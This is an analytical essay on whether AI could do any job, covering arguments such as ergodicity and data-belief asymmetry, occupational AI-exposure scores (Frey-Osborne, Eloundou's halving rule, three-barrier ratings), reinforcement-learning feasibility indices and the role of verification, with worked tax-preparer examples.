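Landgrebe and Smith's objection is about the complexity of the world as much as the method of learning. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025), they argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system such as a human being in a changing environment.

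The argument depends on the concept of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average for one case over a long time matches the average over many cases. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a non-ergodic gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, then after 100 rounds the expected average is about $13,150, while a player with equal numbers of wins and losses has about 52 cents. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge a typical player's result.

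A machine learning model's low error rate in training predicts its future performance only if future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep producing new kinds of situations. They conclude that no amount of training can ensure adequate performance.

They also respond to the argument from the brain, saying that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. Even if it is true, they argue, nobody could measure the starting state a simulation would need, which covers roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and everything in the environment that affects them. This is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but it does not apply to building something else that does the same work.

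The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) replies to the book's first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith give evidence that no known mathematics can fully model complex systems, but their conclusion requires that no mathematics ever could. They offer no proof of this comparable to Turing's proof that computers cannot solve certain problems. Rapaport also doubts that a full model is necessary. Engineers built steam engines without being able to analyze them completely, and people drive cars without fully understanding traffic, though they have a fair number of accidents. An artificial system would only have to perform within the human range.

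In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith write that a machine can emulate the mind only partially, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. This comparison supports the case against them, because partial forecasts are good enough for airlines and farmers to rely on. They may still be right that novelty makes systems unreliable in some jobs. Settling this requires measuring how much novelty a job contains and how well a system copes with it, and the results will probably differ between a payroll clerk and a diplomat.

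### Reasoning that runs ahead of the evidence

The management scholars Felin and Holweg quote Kahneman's remark and disagree with it. They argue that AI systems predict from past data, whereas people form theories that go beyond the data and run experiments to produce new evidence. They call this gap between belief and available evidence "data-belief asymmetry" and consider it essential to new knowledge.

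Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds, and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. Lord Kelvin agreed, and in 1903 the New York Times guessed that success would take between one and ten million years. Samuel Langley's aircraft failed in public that autumn. Nine weeks later the Wright brothers flew. They had broken the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and looked for the data each part required. Felin and Holweg think that a system which matched its beliefs to the evidence would have reached LeConte's conclusion. They also argue that a language model trained on everything written by 1633 would have contradicted Galileo's view that the Earth goes around the Sun, because most of the books it was trained on contradicted it.

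The example of the Wright brothers is less clear than it looks, since Felin and Holweg admit that they chose it because the unlikely belief turned out to be true. Many people have held beliefs that went beyond the evidence and were wrong, including the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who published widely on astrology. The Wrights were different because they tested their ideas. An artificial system that could propose a wing shape, test it in a wind tunnel and learn from the measured lift would also gain data that no book contained. The imaginary model of 1633 cannot do this because it can learn only from existing texts.

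The new theorems show that Felin and Holweg's description of language models as engines that restate their training text is also out of date. They say in a footnote that they are comparing people with past and current AI, and that future systems might replicate the kinds of reasoning they describe. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) notes that they never rule out a computational account of human thought. Their argument is therefore about existing methods and does not refute the claim that every job can be learned in principle.

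*On the Creativity of AI Agents* makes a narrower version of the objection. It accepts that AI agents can work between and beyond the examples they have seen, but denies that they can yet change the terms in which people think about a subject. Even if this is right, it would rule out few jobs. Most scientists never overturn the framework of their field, and tax preparers are supposed to work within existing rules.

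### Jobs that call for a human being

Some jobs, such as juror and priest, seem to be exceptions however capable machines become. A system might weigh testimony more accurately than twelve citizens can, but a jury trial is supposed to give the defendant a judgment by fellow citizens, who live under the same laws and share responsibility for the verdict. Software could write a sermon and might comfort the bereaved, but in a church where only ordained people can perform sacraments, a machine could not perform one by saying the same words.

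Whether these jobs refute the claim depends on how they are defined. If a juror's job is to reach accurate verdicts, the argument from the brain applies to it as it does to any other job. If the job is to take part in judgment as a citizen, no machine can do it, however capable it is. This broader definition seems closer to what people want from a jury. It makes "AI can do any job" strictly false, but leaves open whether AI could do all the reasoning that jurors do.

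This differs from the rule that only a person may hold a paid tax preparer's identification number, because a client who receives a correct return has what they paid for, whether a person or a machine prepared it. A useful test is whether the people served would feel cheated, as defendants and parishioners probably would, if they learned that a machine had produced the same words a person would have.

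Customers' preferences create many more doubtful cases, such as nursing, teaching and therapy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* describes a related category of "moral limits", tasks that may call for a person to exercise moral judgment. Such boundaries can move. When the AI researcher Yann LeCun told the 2017 conference that people would always prefer emotional contact with other people, Kahneman thought he was probably wrong and expected many old people to prefer a friendly robot to care from their children. Kahneman was guessing, but his example shows why a preference for human workers is a weaker barrier to automation than a job definition that requires them.

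### What could count against the claim

A failure by an existing system cannot refute a claim about every system that people could build. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, even though it limits what they can conclude from their criticism of benchmarks. They cite OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that some models could reproduce solutions from memory. Memorized solutions inflate a model's score and faulty tests lower it, but neither problem is evidence about what a future machine could do.

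Evidence against the claim would have to undermine one of its premises. Neuroscientists might discover that the brain depends on a process no artificial system could reproduce or replace. Mathematicians might repair the proof of intractability by using the actual structure of the data in some line of work. Neither has happened, but these possibilities show that the claim is open to some kinds of evidence.

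Landgrebe and Smith also argue that machines cannot cope with sequences they have never seen. This leads to a testable prediction that machines will fail tests whose material is constantly renewed and kept out of training. DAPLab's invented tax cases are a modest counterexample, but the cases follow published rules, so Landgrebe and Smith could reply that they are not new in the relevant sense. If systems kept failing at some skill for decades, despite better methods and far more data, it would be reasonable to doubt that anyone could train a machine to do it. Those failures would not disprove the claim that every job can be learned in principle, but few people would have a reason to care about that claim.

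The claim is still useful against the argument that a job is safe forever because no machine can do it now. LeConte dismissed flight "in spite of the testimony of birds", but birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, so anyone who called it impossible had to explain why a machine could not do what a bird did. People who claim that some skill will always be beyond machines must likewise explain why a machine could not do what a brain does. But people had watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an airplane, and birds gave no hint of when that would happen or what an airplane would cost. An accounting firm deciding whether to train new preparers needs to know when a machine will be able to do their work and how much it will cost.

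## The view that task descriptions show what AI can automate

Testing a machine on a job is the most direct way to find out whether it can do it, but a good test takes a lot of work and covers little. TaxLab, for example, needed thousands of checked rules to cover part of one occupation. Many economists use a quicker method, in which they, other people or AI models judge from short descriptions of an occupation's tasks which ones AI could do or speed up. The economists then combine these judgments into a score for the occupation, without testing any AI system on the work.

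The main advantage of O*NET's task descriptions is that researchers can combine them with employment figures to estimate how much of the whole workforce a technology might affect. The method is also cheap. In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) had three language models classify 23,850 pairs of tasks and activities from all of O*NET's occupations for under $100. Scores can also be ready before firms adopt a technology, when people choosing a career most need them. Records of actual use come later, and as Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) point out in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, they reflect only what happens on a particular platform.

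O*NET's coverage is less complete outside the United States. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, note that it describes American jobs in American terms and has no separate category for data workers, who often live in poorer countries and do work that AI systems depend on. Researchers elsewhere have to match O*NET's occupations to their own country's. Two economists who studied chatbots in Denmark could include only the occupations with a clean match.

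All these methods assume that a sentence or two about a task is enough to tell whether a machine could do it. They differ in who makes the judgment and what they compare the description with.

### From routine tasks to patents

According to Epoch AI's review, this line of research arguably began with the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane (2003). They called a task routine if a worker could do it by following explicit rules, and non-routine if it took problem-solving or complex communication. They also separated cognitive tasks from manual ones, which gave four groups. They scored occupations using ratings the US government had collected for the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, O*NET's predecessor.

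The scores were based on the theory that computers could take over only routine tasks, which people knew how to write down as rules, because programmers have to spell out what a computer should do. In tax preparation, for example, computing the tax is a routine cognitive task, while advising a client about next year is not. Under this theory, computers would replace workers in routine tasks and make workers in non-routine tasks more productive, and the evidence on demand for labor fitted this prediction. Machine learning weakened the theory because a system that learns from examples does not need anyone to write the rules, and many tasks that economists had rated non-routine became easier to automate.

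Carl Frey and Michael Osborne (2013) produced the first general scores for AI across the whole economy. Their method had four steps:

1. They asked AI researchers whether machines could fully automate each of 70 occupations. The question was about technical capability, not about whether employers would want to.
2. They chose nine O*NET variables that describe what they thought machines would find hardest: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.
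3. They fitted a statistical model that predicted the experts' labels from the nine variables, and used it to estimate a probability of automation for the remaining occupations.
4. They counted the workers in occupations with a probability above 70%.

An estimated 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. A chart reproduced in *Expertise*, lecture slides by Autor and Thompson (2026), puts another 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk. Telemarketers and insurance underwriters were rated among the most automatable, and recreational therapists among the least.

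An occupation scored high if it resembled, on nine variables, the occupations that experts thought machines could take over. The score is the model's estimated probability that the experts' label would apply to that occupation, and it doesn't specify a date. The method therefore cannot forecast job losses, although many people have quoted the 47% as a forecast. If the experts were wrong about the 70 occupations, the model would have extended their mistakes to hundreds of others.

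Frey and Osborne also gave everyone in an occupation the same score. Melanie Arntz and colleagues (2016) objected that automation usually affects only some of the tasks in a job, and that people with the same job title do different things. One insurance underwriter might spend the day applying a table of rates, while another negotiates with brokers. Arntz and colleagues used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, and estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores varied with those tasks. They estimated that only 9% of jobs across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were at high risk.

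The two percentages cover different countries, but most of the drop seems to come from the change in method. Arntz and colleagues had no new evidence about machines and started from scores based on the same experts' opinions. Other researchers who scored tasks instead of whole occupations also found much smaller shares at high risk.

Edward Felten and colleagues (2018, 2021) tried to connect the scores to measured progress in AI. They linked benchmarks, such as tests of image recognition, to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. At first they did this themselves with advice from computer science students, and later they surveyed online workers. An occupation scores high if it relies on abilities that people consider related to the benchmarks. Actuaries and financial examiners are near the top of the 2021 ranking, and dancers are near the bottom. Researchers can update these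 scores as benchmarks improve, but it is unclear how well a yes-or-no survey answer captures the relation between a benchmark and a human ability.

Michael Webb (2019) used patents rather than opinions to measure how exposed occupations are to AI. His program extracted pairs of verbs and nouns from the text of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. For example, a patent for a machine that sorts fruit would raise the score of an occupation whose tasks include sorting fruit. He could measure exposure to robots and ordinary software in the same way, using patents for those technologies. Clinical laboratory technicians and power plant operators scored high on AI, while mail carriers and college instructors scored low. A patent suggests that somebody thought an invention worth protecting, but it does not show that the invention works well enough to use. Webb's patents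 also predate language models, which may be why college instructors scored so low.

### The halving rule

The most widely used exposure scores now come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study led by researchers at OpenAI. The study counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half without lowering the quality of the work. Quality is considered equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

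Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's best model. They were to assume that the model could take in 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing from the past year unless the worker supplied it. They then put each task into one of four categories:

- E0: the model would not halve the time, or would make the work worse. Tasks that need a great deal of human contact also belong here.
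- E1: the model alone, through a service such as ChatGPT, would halve the time.
- E2: the model alone would not, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would.
- E3: the time would fall significantly if the worker also had a system that could read and create images.

Repairing faulty products is E0 because it requires manual work. Prescribing allergy medicine is E2, although according to the instructions a person still has to make the final decision. Eloundou and colleagues treat E3 as part of E2 in their results.

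Both people and an early version of GPT-4 applied these rules. The people were the researchers themselves and contractors experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. They mostly labeled general work activities, often without knowing which occupations the activities belonged to, and this caused some errors. For example, no single label fits "Execute sales or other financial transactions", because the activity covers both casino cashiers, who hand over cash in person, and online merchants, who do everything on a computer.

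The researchers then turned the labels into three scores for each occupation. If e₁ is the share of its tasks in E1, and e₂ the share in E2 or E3, the scores are

α = e₁,  β = e₁ + ½e₂,  ζ = e₁ + e₂.

The lowest score, α, counts only what the model could do by itself. The highest, ζ, also counts what additional software might make possible. The middle score, β, gives half credit for what the software adds, because someone would still have to invest in building it. In most of the analysis, tasks that O*NET lists as core to an occupation count twice as much as supplemental ones.

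In the best-known finding, which uses β, about 80% of US workers are in occupations that score at least 10%, and about 19% are in occupations that score at least 50%. A shorter version that Science published in 2024 gives 18.5% for the second figure. Because β gives E2 tasks half credit, an occupation can reach 10% with a fifth of its tasks in E2 and none in E1. Other scores give very different results. By the human ratings, 3% of workers have more than half of their tasks exposed under α, while up to 49% have half or more exposed under ζ. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers and roofers' helpers, have no exposed tasks under any score.

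### Three scores for one tax preparer

Tax preparers are one of 15 occupations that the human raters considered fully exposed under ζ, so the raters cannot have labeled any of their tasks E0. The table illustrates the rules with five of these tasks. Its labels are not the raters' own.

| Task | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explain tax law to a client | E1 | The model can draft a plain explanation from a short text |
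| Interview clients | E2 | Software could transcribe the answers and suggest the next question |
| Look up unusual cases | E2 | The model needs a search tool to find current rules |
| Compute the tax and complete the forms | E2 | The model needs a link to tax software |
| Review financial records | E3 | Many records are scans |

One task in five is E1, and the other four need additional software or image reading. The scores are therefore

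α = 1/5 = 20%,  β = (1 + ½ × 4)/5 = 60%,  ζ = 5/5 = 100%.

All three describe the same person, tasks and technology. A journalist could use the same labels to report that AI affects either a fifth of a tax preparer's work or all of it.

Smaller choices also change the scores. If explaining the law is a supplemental task and the other four are core, α falls to 11% and β to 56%. If a rater instead decides that interviewing clients needs too much human contact and labels it E0, β falls to 50% and ζ to 80%.

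The half credit for E2 is also a choice. Mouchel and colleagues replace it with a variable weight, δ, between 0 and 1. In the example, the score becomes 20% + δ × 80%, so the preparer passes the 50% mark once δ exceeds 0.375. They also built a new index from the ratings of seven language models and adjusted it to match how people use Anthropic's Claude. With this index, they find fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores do at the usual weight of one half, but more when they count only direct exposure. They conclude that "no data can settle" the right weight, because it depends on how much credit someone wants to give to software that does not exist yet.

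### Exposure, use and replacement

The raters judged what a model could speed up, and for E2 tasks they had to imagine the software, so a score of 100% does not mean that AI already does the work. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, uses β but cautions that it "is not a record of workers completing tasks with AI". In an example from Anthropic (2026), authorizing drug refills has the highest possible exposure score, although the company had not observed Claude doing it. Legal constraints or a need for special software can keep such a task out of the records of Claude's use. Pharmacies might also use another company's system, so a task missing from those records is weak evidence that nobody uses AI for it.

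Over four reports, 97% of the tasks Anthropic observed fell into categories that the 2023 scores rate as feasible. The scores seem good at ruling tasks out but less good at showing which of the remaining tasks people will give to AI.

A high score also doesn't mean that AI will replace the worker, because a task meets the threshold if AI halves the time it takes. Suppose a tax preparer works 40 hours a week and spends eight hours on each of the five tasks in the table. If software halves the time for every task, she still has 20 hours of work, and the firm can give her twice as many clients or employ fewer preparers. If she has only the model itself, and it halves the time she spends explaining tax law, she saves four hours. She would save less if that task took up less of her week, but an unweighted count of tasks would not reflect this.

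The score is somewhat informative about automation. When Eloundou and colleagues labeled tasks themselves, they found that a 50% saving corresponded closely to whether the technology could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. But their definition of exposure doesn't distinguish technology that helps workers from technology that displaces them. Real savings may also fall on either side of the 50% threshold. Tax AI saved about a third of preparation time, which would fall short, while one senior accountant who used the system saved more than 90%.

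Autor and Thompson complain that economists "habitually equate" exposure with job loss. In their model, the effect on jobs and wages depends on which tasks a machine takes over. If an occupation loses a quarter of its tasks and those tasks needed the most expertise, more people can do the remaining work, so employment rises while wages stagnate or fall. If the lost tasks needed little expertise, the remaining workers are specialists, whose wages rise while employment stays level or falls. Their examples are taxi drivers, who became more numerous after 2000 while their relative wages fell, and proofreaders, whose numbers shrank while their relative wages rose. An exposure score that counts the share of tasks lost would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict which outcome will follow.

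### How far the scores agree

If task descriptions show what AI can automate, different ways of reading them should give similar answers. Epoch AI compared several sets of scores occupation by occupation. One set came from Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018), who had online workers answer 23 questions about each activity's suitability for machine learning. Of the measures focused on AI, Brynjolfsson's and Felten's agreed best, but one explained only 8% of the variance in the other (a correlation of about 0.28). Other pairs of AI measures were uncorrelated.

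That comparison left out the 2023 scores because the data were not yet public. Eloundou and colleagues made their own comparison and found that their scores correlated positively with Brynjolfsson's and with Webb's software scores. Their scores had little relation to Felten's and a slightly negative one to Frey and Osborne's after accounting for the other measures. More recent scores have not resolved the disagreement. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite a 2026 study in which Gimbel and colleagues compared seven leading measures and found that they agreed least about the most exposed occupations.

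A common defense is that the measures "capture different components of AI exposure", as the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues put it in 2020. This is plausible because Felten's scores concern human abilities, Webb's concern patented inventions, and Eloundou's concern time saved with a language model. For example, a patent for sorting crops may matter to a farm worker whose job involves little reading or writing. Lund and colleagues cite as evidence Frank and colleagues (2025), who found that a combination of five measures was more closely related to unemployment risk than any single one. This evidence is not conclusive, because combining the measures could also help if each were only a noisy version of the others.

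If the measures capture different things, as this defense holds, an occupation can be "highly exposed to AI" on one measure and not on another, so anyone who uses the phrase needs to say which measure they mean. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, average five measures to deal with the disagreement. This protects a student from relying on one bad score, but the average of a patent count and a time saving is hard to interpret.

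Disagreement between raters who use the same rules is harder to defend. In the 2023 study, people and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 in 80.8% of cases. They would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because each assigned E1 to only about 15% of tasks. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 labels was only 0.22 for E1, compared with 0.59 for β and 0.65 for ζ. When the researchers changed GPT-4's instructions slightly, it gave the same β value to only 76% of tasks. Agreement about whole occupations was better, because some of these errors cancel out when researchers average many tasks.

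*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) repeated the procedure with three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Agreement fell as low as 57%, even though the rules and tasks were identical. Average exposure ranged from 14% to 51% of a job's tasks, according to Northwestern University's summary of the study, *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* One model rated 3% of occupations as high risk, and another rated 51% that way. Whether exposure appeared to go with falling employment in US counties also depended on which model did the rating. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports exposure scores for economists of 10% from GPT-4, just over 50% from GPT-5 and 80% from Claude.

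Part of the increase since GPT-4 may be genuine, because AI has improved and newer models were trained on text about what current systems can do. But this cannot explain why Gemini and Claude, which came out within a year of each other, differ so much. The Financial Times suggests that they interpret the question differently. Claude rated supervisors of all kinds, from chief executives to factory foremen, as highly exposed, apparently on the grounds that AI tools could manage people. Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores.

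According to Lund and colleagues, the models gave stable results for purely physical and purely linguistic work, and differed most over supervisors and jobs that mix thinking with physical work. A description such as "supervise staff" leaves out most of what a rater would need to know, including whether the staff would accept instructions from software, and better raters could not recover that information. The assumption that a short description is enough therefore looks doubtful, at least for these jobs.

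Yin and colleagues also object that the method is circular, because it uses AI to rate what AI can do. Human raters avoid this problem, but most of the people who labeled tasks in 2023 had never done the jobs in question, though they knew language models well. Eloundou and colleagues warn against treating either the human or the AI labels as the standard for judging the other. Records of AI use are not neutral either. Yin and Ogut (2026) found in *Who Uses AI?* that scores based on these records change with the choice of platform, because each platform attracts different workers.

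Other studies suggest that the scoring rules are partly to blame. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) had eight models rate tasks in government jobs. They agreed substantially on which tasks were more exposed, but only moderately on the level of exposure. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models scored how learnable tasks are and agreed on more than 93% of the decisions at an initial screening step. More precise questions may therefore make ratings more consistent, although consistent raters can still be wrong in the same way. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin still calls the scores useful indicators of where AI is advancing fastest, and asks researchers to report a range.

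### Separating the barriers

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga attribute much of the disagreement to the use of one number for several barriers. AI may be unable to take over a task because it requires too much thought, requires a body, or is legally reserved for certain people. They keep the halving rule but rate each task on three separate scales.

| Level | Cognitive complexity | Deployment difficulty | Regulatory restrictions |
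|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | What to do is obvious | Entirely digital | None |
| 1 | A complete manual could cover it | Sensing or moving around, without handling objects | Customers expect a professional |
| 2 | Needs judgment within guidelines | Handling objects in a controlled setting | Professional standards or liability |
| 3 | Needs a specialist | Handling objects in an unpredictable setting | A statute reserves the act for license holders |
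| 4 | Creates knowledge or methods that others can adopt | Sensing, moving and handling together under time pressure | The act requires a human being by definition |

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga also split tasks that combine different activities. O*NET lists diagnosing health problems as a single task for chiropractors, but it includes reading medical histories, examining patients and interpreting X-rays. They divide it into three activities. Gathering information from histories rates 2 for thought and 1 for both deployment and regulation, while examining the patient rates 3 on all three scales. If the whole task had a single label, raters would have had to guess which part mattered most.

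Three models from different companies rate each activity independently. If they disagree, each is shown all three sets of reasons, without being told whose they are, and rates the activity again. A majority vote then decides, which produces a final rating on all three scales for 98.5% of activities. Agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than independent agreement, because the reasons can sway the ratings. Some of the results also look debatable. For example, the models gave diagnosing a chiropractor's patient a 3 for deployment, the same as the physical examination, although a chiropractor who already has the findings could presumably make the diagnosis without touching the patient.

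The resulting estimate is that current AI could at least halve the time needed for tasks that make up 40.2% of US working time. These tasks need no more than judgment within guidelines, are entirely digital, and face no professional or legal barrier. Professional standards, statutes and the need for a human prevent AI from taking on another 19.6%. The rest is out of reach for cognitive or physical reasons. Acts that only a person can perform by definition, such as a juror's deliberation or a priest's sacrament, make it strictly false that AI can do "any job", but they take up only 0.1% of working time.

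An employer can learn more from three ratings than from one score, because the barriers change at different speeds. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga expect cognitive ability to advance fastest, robots more slowly, and laws to change most slowly. If a law is the only barrier to automating a digital task, people may keep doing it for years after a machine can.

The regulatory scale measures whether rules prevent a licensed worker from using AI, not whether they prevent AI from working alone. For example, only a person can hold a paid tax preparer's identification number. That rule doesn't stop the person from using software, so it would hardly count as a barrier on this scale, but it would matter a great deal to a firm that wanted no human preparers. A version of the scale for full automation would classify far more licensed work as blocked.

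The cognitive scale has a different weakness. The 40.2% depends on the assumption that current AI can handle tasks up to level 2, and the researchers did not test any system on the tasks themselves. Their own evidence suggests that this limit is too low in some fields. They cite FrontierMath, a set of original problems written by professional mathematicians, on which the best score for the three easier tiers rose from under 2% in November 2024 to 50% by March 2026. They consider this consistent with level 3. Yet models may struggle with some level 2 work, such as handling an upset client, because the scale ranks tasks by how much expertise a person needs, and machines need not acquire abilities in that order. Research mathematics is very hard for people, but many of its answers are easy to check, which helps in training models.

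## The view that the right question is what AI can be trained to do

An exposure score reflects the AI its raters had in mind, so it can go out of date as soon as developers train a better model. Some researchers instead try to measure what AI can be trained to do. Their results should last longer, because the properties that make a task easy to learn change more slowly than the models do. These results are also more informative than the claim that AI can do any job in principle, which doesn't distinguish between jobs.

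### Suitability for machine learning

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell started from an observation by the philosopher Michael Polanyi that people know more than they can tell. Most people recognize faces easily but cannot explain how, which rules out ordinary programming but not machine learning. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, listed eight properties of a task that suits the technology:

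- It turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs.
- Large digital sets of examples exist, or people can create them.
- It has clear goals and gives clear feedback.
- It needs no long chains of reasoning that depend on background knowledge or common sense.
- Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision.
- Some errors are tolerable.
- It does not change quickly.
- It requires no special dexterity or mobility.

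Completing a tax return has several of these properties, but tax law changes often and clients tolerate few errors. In law, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell thought a system could learn to find documents relevant to a case but would have much more trouble interviewing witnesses.

The list was written on the assumption that systems would learn mostly from labeled examples, the dominant method in 2017. Go and chess were already exceptions to the rule against tasks that need long reasoning, because a computer can simulate the games perfectly and generate millions of practice examples. Models have since proved theorems, which makes that rule look out of date, while clear feedback has become more important.

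Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, expanded the list into 23 statements. Online workers rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale for 2,069 O*NET work activities, which cover 18,156 tasks in 964 occupations. An activity's average rating is its "suitability for machine learning". Occupation scores ranged from 2.78 for massage therapists to 3.9 for concierges and mechanical drafters. Economists, at 3.46, were close to the average.

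Scores varied nearly three times as much between tasks as between occupations. Most occupations included some suitable tasks, but few if any consisted entirely of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that employers would gain more from redesigning jobs than from trying to automate entire jobs. Part of the similarity between occupations may come from averaging, which pulls scores toward the middle. Some results are also hard to believe. For example, funeral directors scored 3.89, higher than brokerage clerks, who spend their days processing records. The raters may have judged the activities reasonably well without picturing the jobs they belonged to.

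### An index for reinforcement learning

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Philip Moreira Tomei and Bouke Klein Teeselink ask the narrower question of which job tasks AI can be trained to do with one method, reinforcement learning (RL). To train a model this way, developers need an environment, which is software that sets a task, lets the model act and scores the result. The RL Feasibility Index estimates how feasible it would be to build one for each of 17,951 O*NET tasks in 894 occupations. AI models rate the tasks and are instructed to assume that training starts from a capable general model and uses methods that exist now or plausibly will within five years.

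The rater first decides whether the task requires a body. If it does, the task scores zero, as 43.9% of the scored tasks did. The rater then scores every remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, writing a justification before each score. The scores depend on the occupation as well as the wording of the task. It is easier to train AI to prepare a statistical assistant's reports, which involve formatting tables of numbers, than a chief sustainability officer's, which involve weighing the views of many people.

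The table applies the eight dimensions to one of a tax preparer's tasks, computing the tax and completing the forms. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 9 |
| Simulability | Software can cheaply reproduce the setting | 9 |
| Observability | The necessary information is in digital form | 7 |
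| Variability | Cases resemble one another | 6 |
| Decision depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 6 |
| Feedback | The model learns often and precisely what it got wrong | 8 |
| Tool access | The model can work through code or text instead of clicking through screens | 7 |
| Tangibility | The task produces something a grader can inspect | 10 |

If S̄ is the mean of the eight scores, the task's index is

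RL = (S̄ − 1)/9 × 100.

The scores add up to 62, so the mean is 7.75 and the index is 6.75/9 × 100 = 75. The index ranges from 0 for a task with all ones to 100 for a task with all tens.

An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by O*NET's importance ratings. If completing forms scores 75 with an importance of 5, and advising on future taxes scores 45 with an importance of 3, their weighted average is (5 × 75 + 3 × 45)/8 = 63.75, compared with 60 unweighted. The weights make almost no difference across occupations, where the weighted and unweighted scores have a correlation of 0.9995. Tax preparers score 70.85, while the average occupation scores 29.0 and the average task that does not need a body scores 52.0.

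The equal weighting of the eight dimensions is harder to justify. A task with the lowest possible score for verification and tens for everything else would get 87.5, although developers would have no reliable way to score the model's attempts. Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task that can be checked but not simulated is no more trainable than one that can be simulated but not checked. But that suggests training needs both, in which case one low score should drag the whole index down. The problem is smaller than it looks because the dimensions mostly rise and fall together, with a single common factor accounting for 69% of their variation, but it could still matter for tasks that score high on some dimensions and low on others.

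### Operators up, musicians down

Across all occupations, the index has a correlation of 0.91 with the main exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues, mostly because physical work scores low on both. When Tomei and Klein Teeselink kept only the tasks that passed the physical screen, the correlation fell to 0.38, and it was slightly negative when they used human raters' exposure scores. Among digital tasks, whether a language model saves time today seems a poor guide to whether developers could train a system to take over the task.

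Power plant operators, railroad conductors and air traffic controllers rank much higher on the RL index than on exposure. Their work involves little text, but they choose among a limited number of actions, and their instruments quickly show whether something has gone wrong. Musicians and chief executives rank lower on the RL index than on exposure. A language model can draft a chief executive's speech, but people disagree about what counts as a good strategy, and software cannot easily simulate a company and its competitors. Microbiologists also rank lower, because their laboratory work scores zero.

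The high scores for operators deserve some caution. Software can simulate an ordinary shift at a power plant repeatedly, but plants employ operators partly to handle emergencies that nobody anticipated, which are harder to simulate. A high rank can also be misleading. Mental health counselors are in the upper half of the index only because so much physical work scores zero. The median is 28.9, and counselors score just a few points above it.

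Three AI models from different companies rated the tasks separately. Their scores correlated at about 0.97 for occupations and 0.87 to 0.90 for single tasks. The level of the scores varied more, with the average occupation scoring 29.0 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 29.3 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 33.1 with GLM-5.3. The rankings are therefore more trustworthy than any particular score, including the tax preparer's 70.85.

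### Why it matters whether anyone can check the work

Language models first learn by imitation, predicting the next word of text that people mostly wrote. In reinforcement learning, as Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the model instead tries to solve problems and is scored on its attempts, so it can only learn what the score rewards.

Suppose a model prepares 100 tax returns and gets ten right. A perfect grader would reward only those ten, but a grader that also accepts one in five of the wrong returns would reward 28, 18 of them wrong. If the grader's mistakes are random, correct returns still earn more on average, so the model improves, though more slowly. If the grader always overlooks the same error, such as a missing deduction, a return with only that error earns full credit, and training does not correct it.

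The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a general rule in 2025. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Such a task has five properties:

1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
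3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. It takes a moment to propose a new diet but years to find out whether it makes people healthier. Preparation can make a task easier to check. Reading someone else's code for errors is slow, but once programmers have written good tests, a computer can check any number of solutions. DAPLab's 3,142 tax rules did something similar for tax returns. Advice on future taxes is more like the diet, because it may take years to find out whether it was good.

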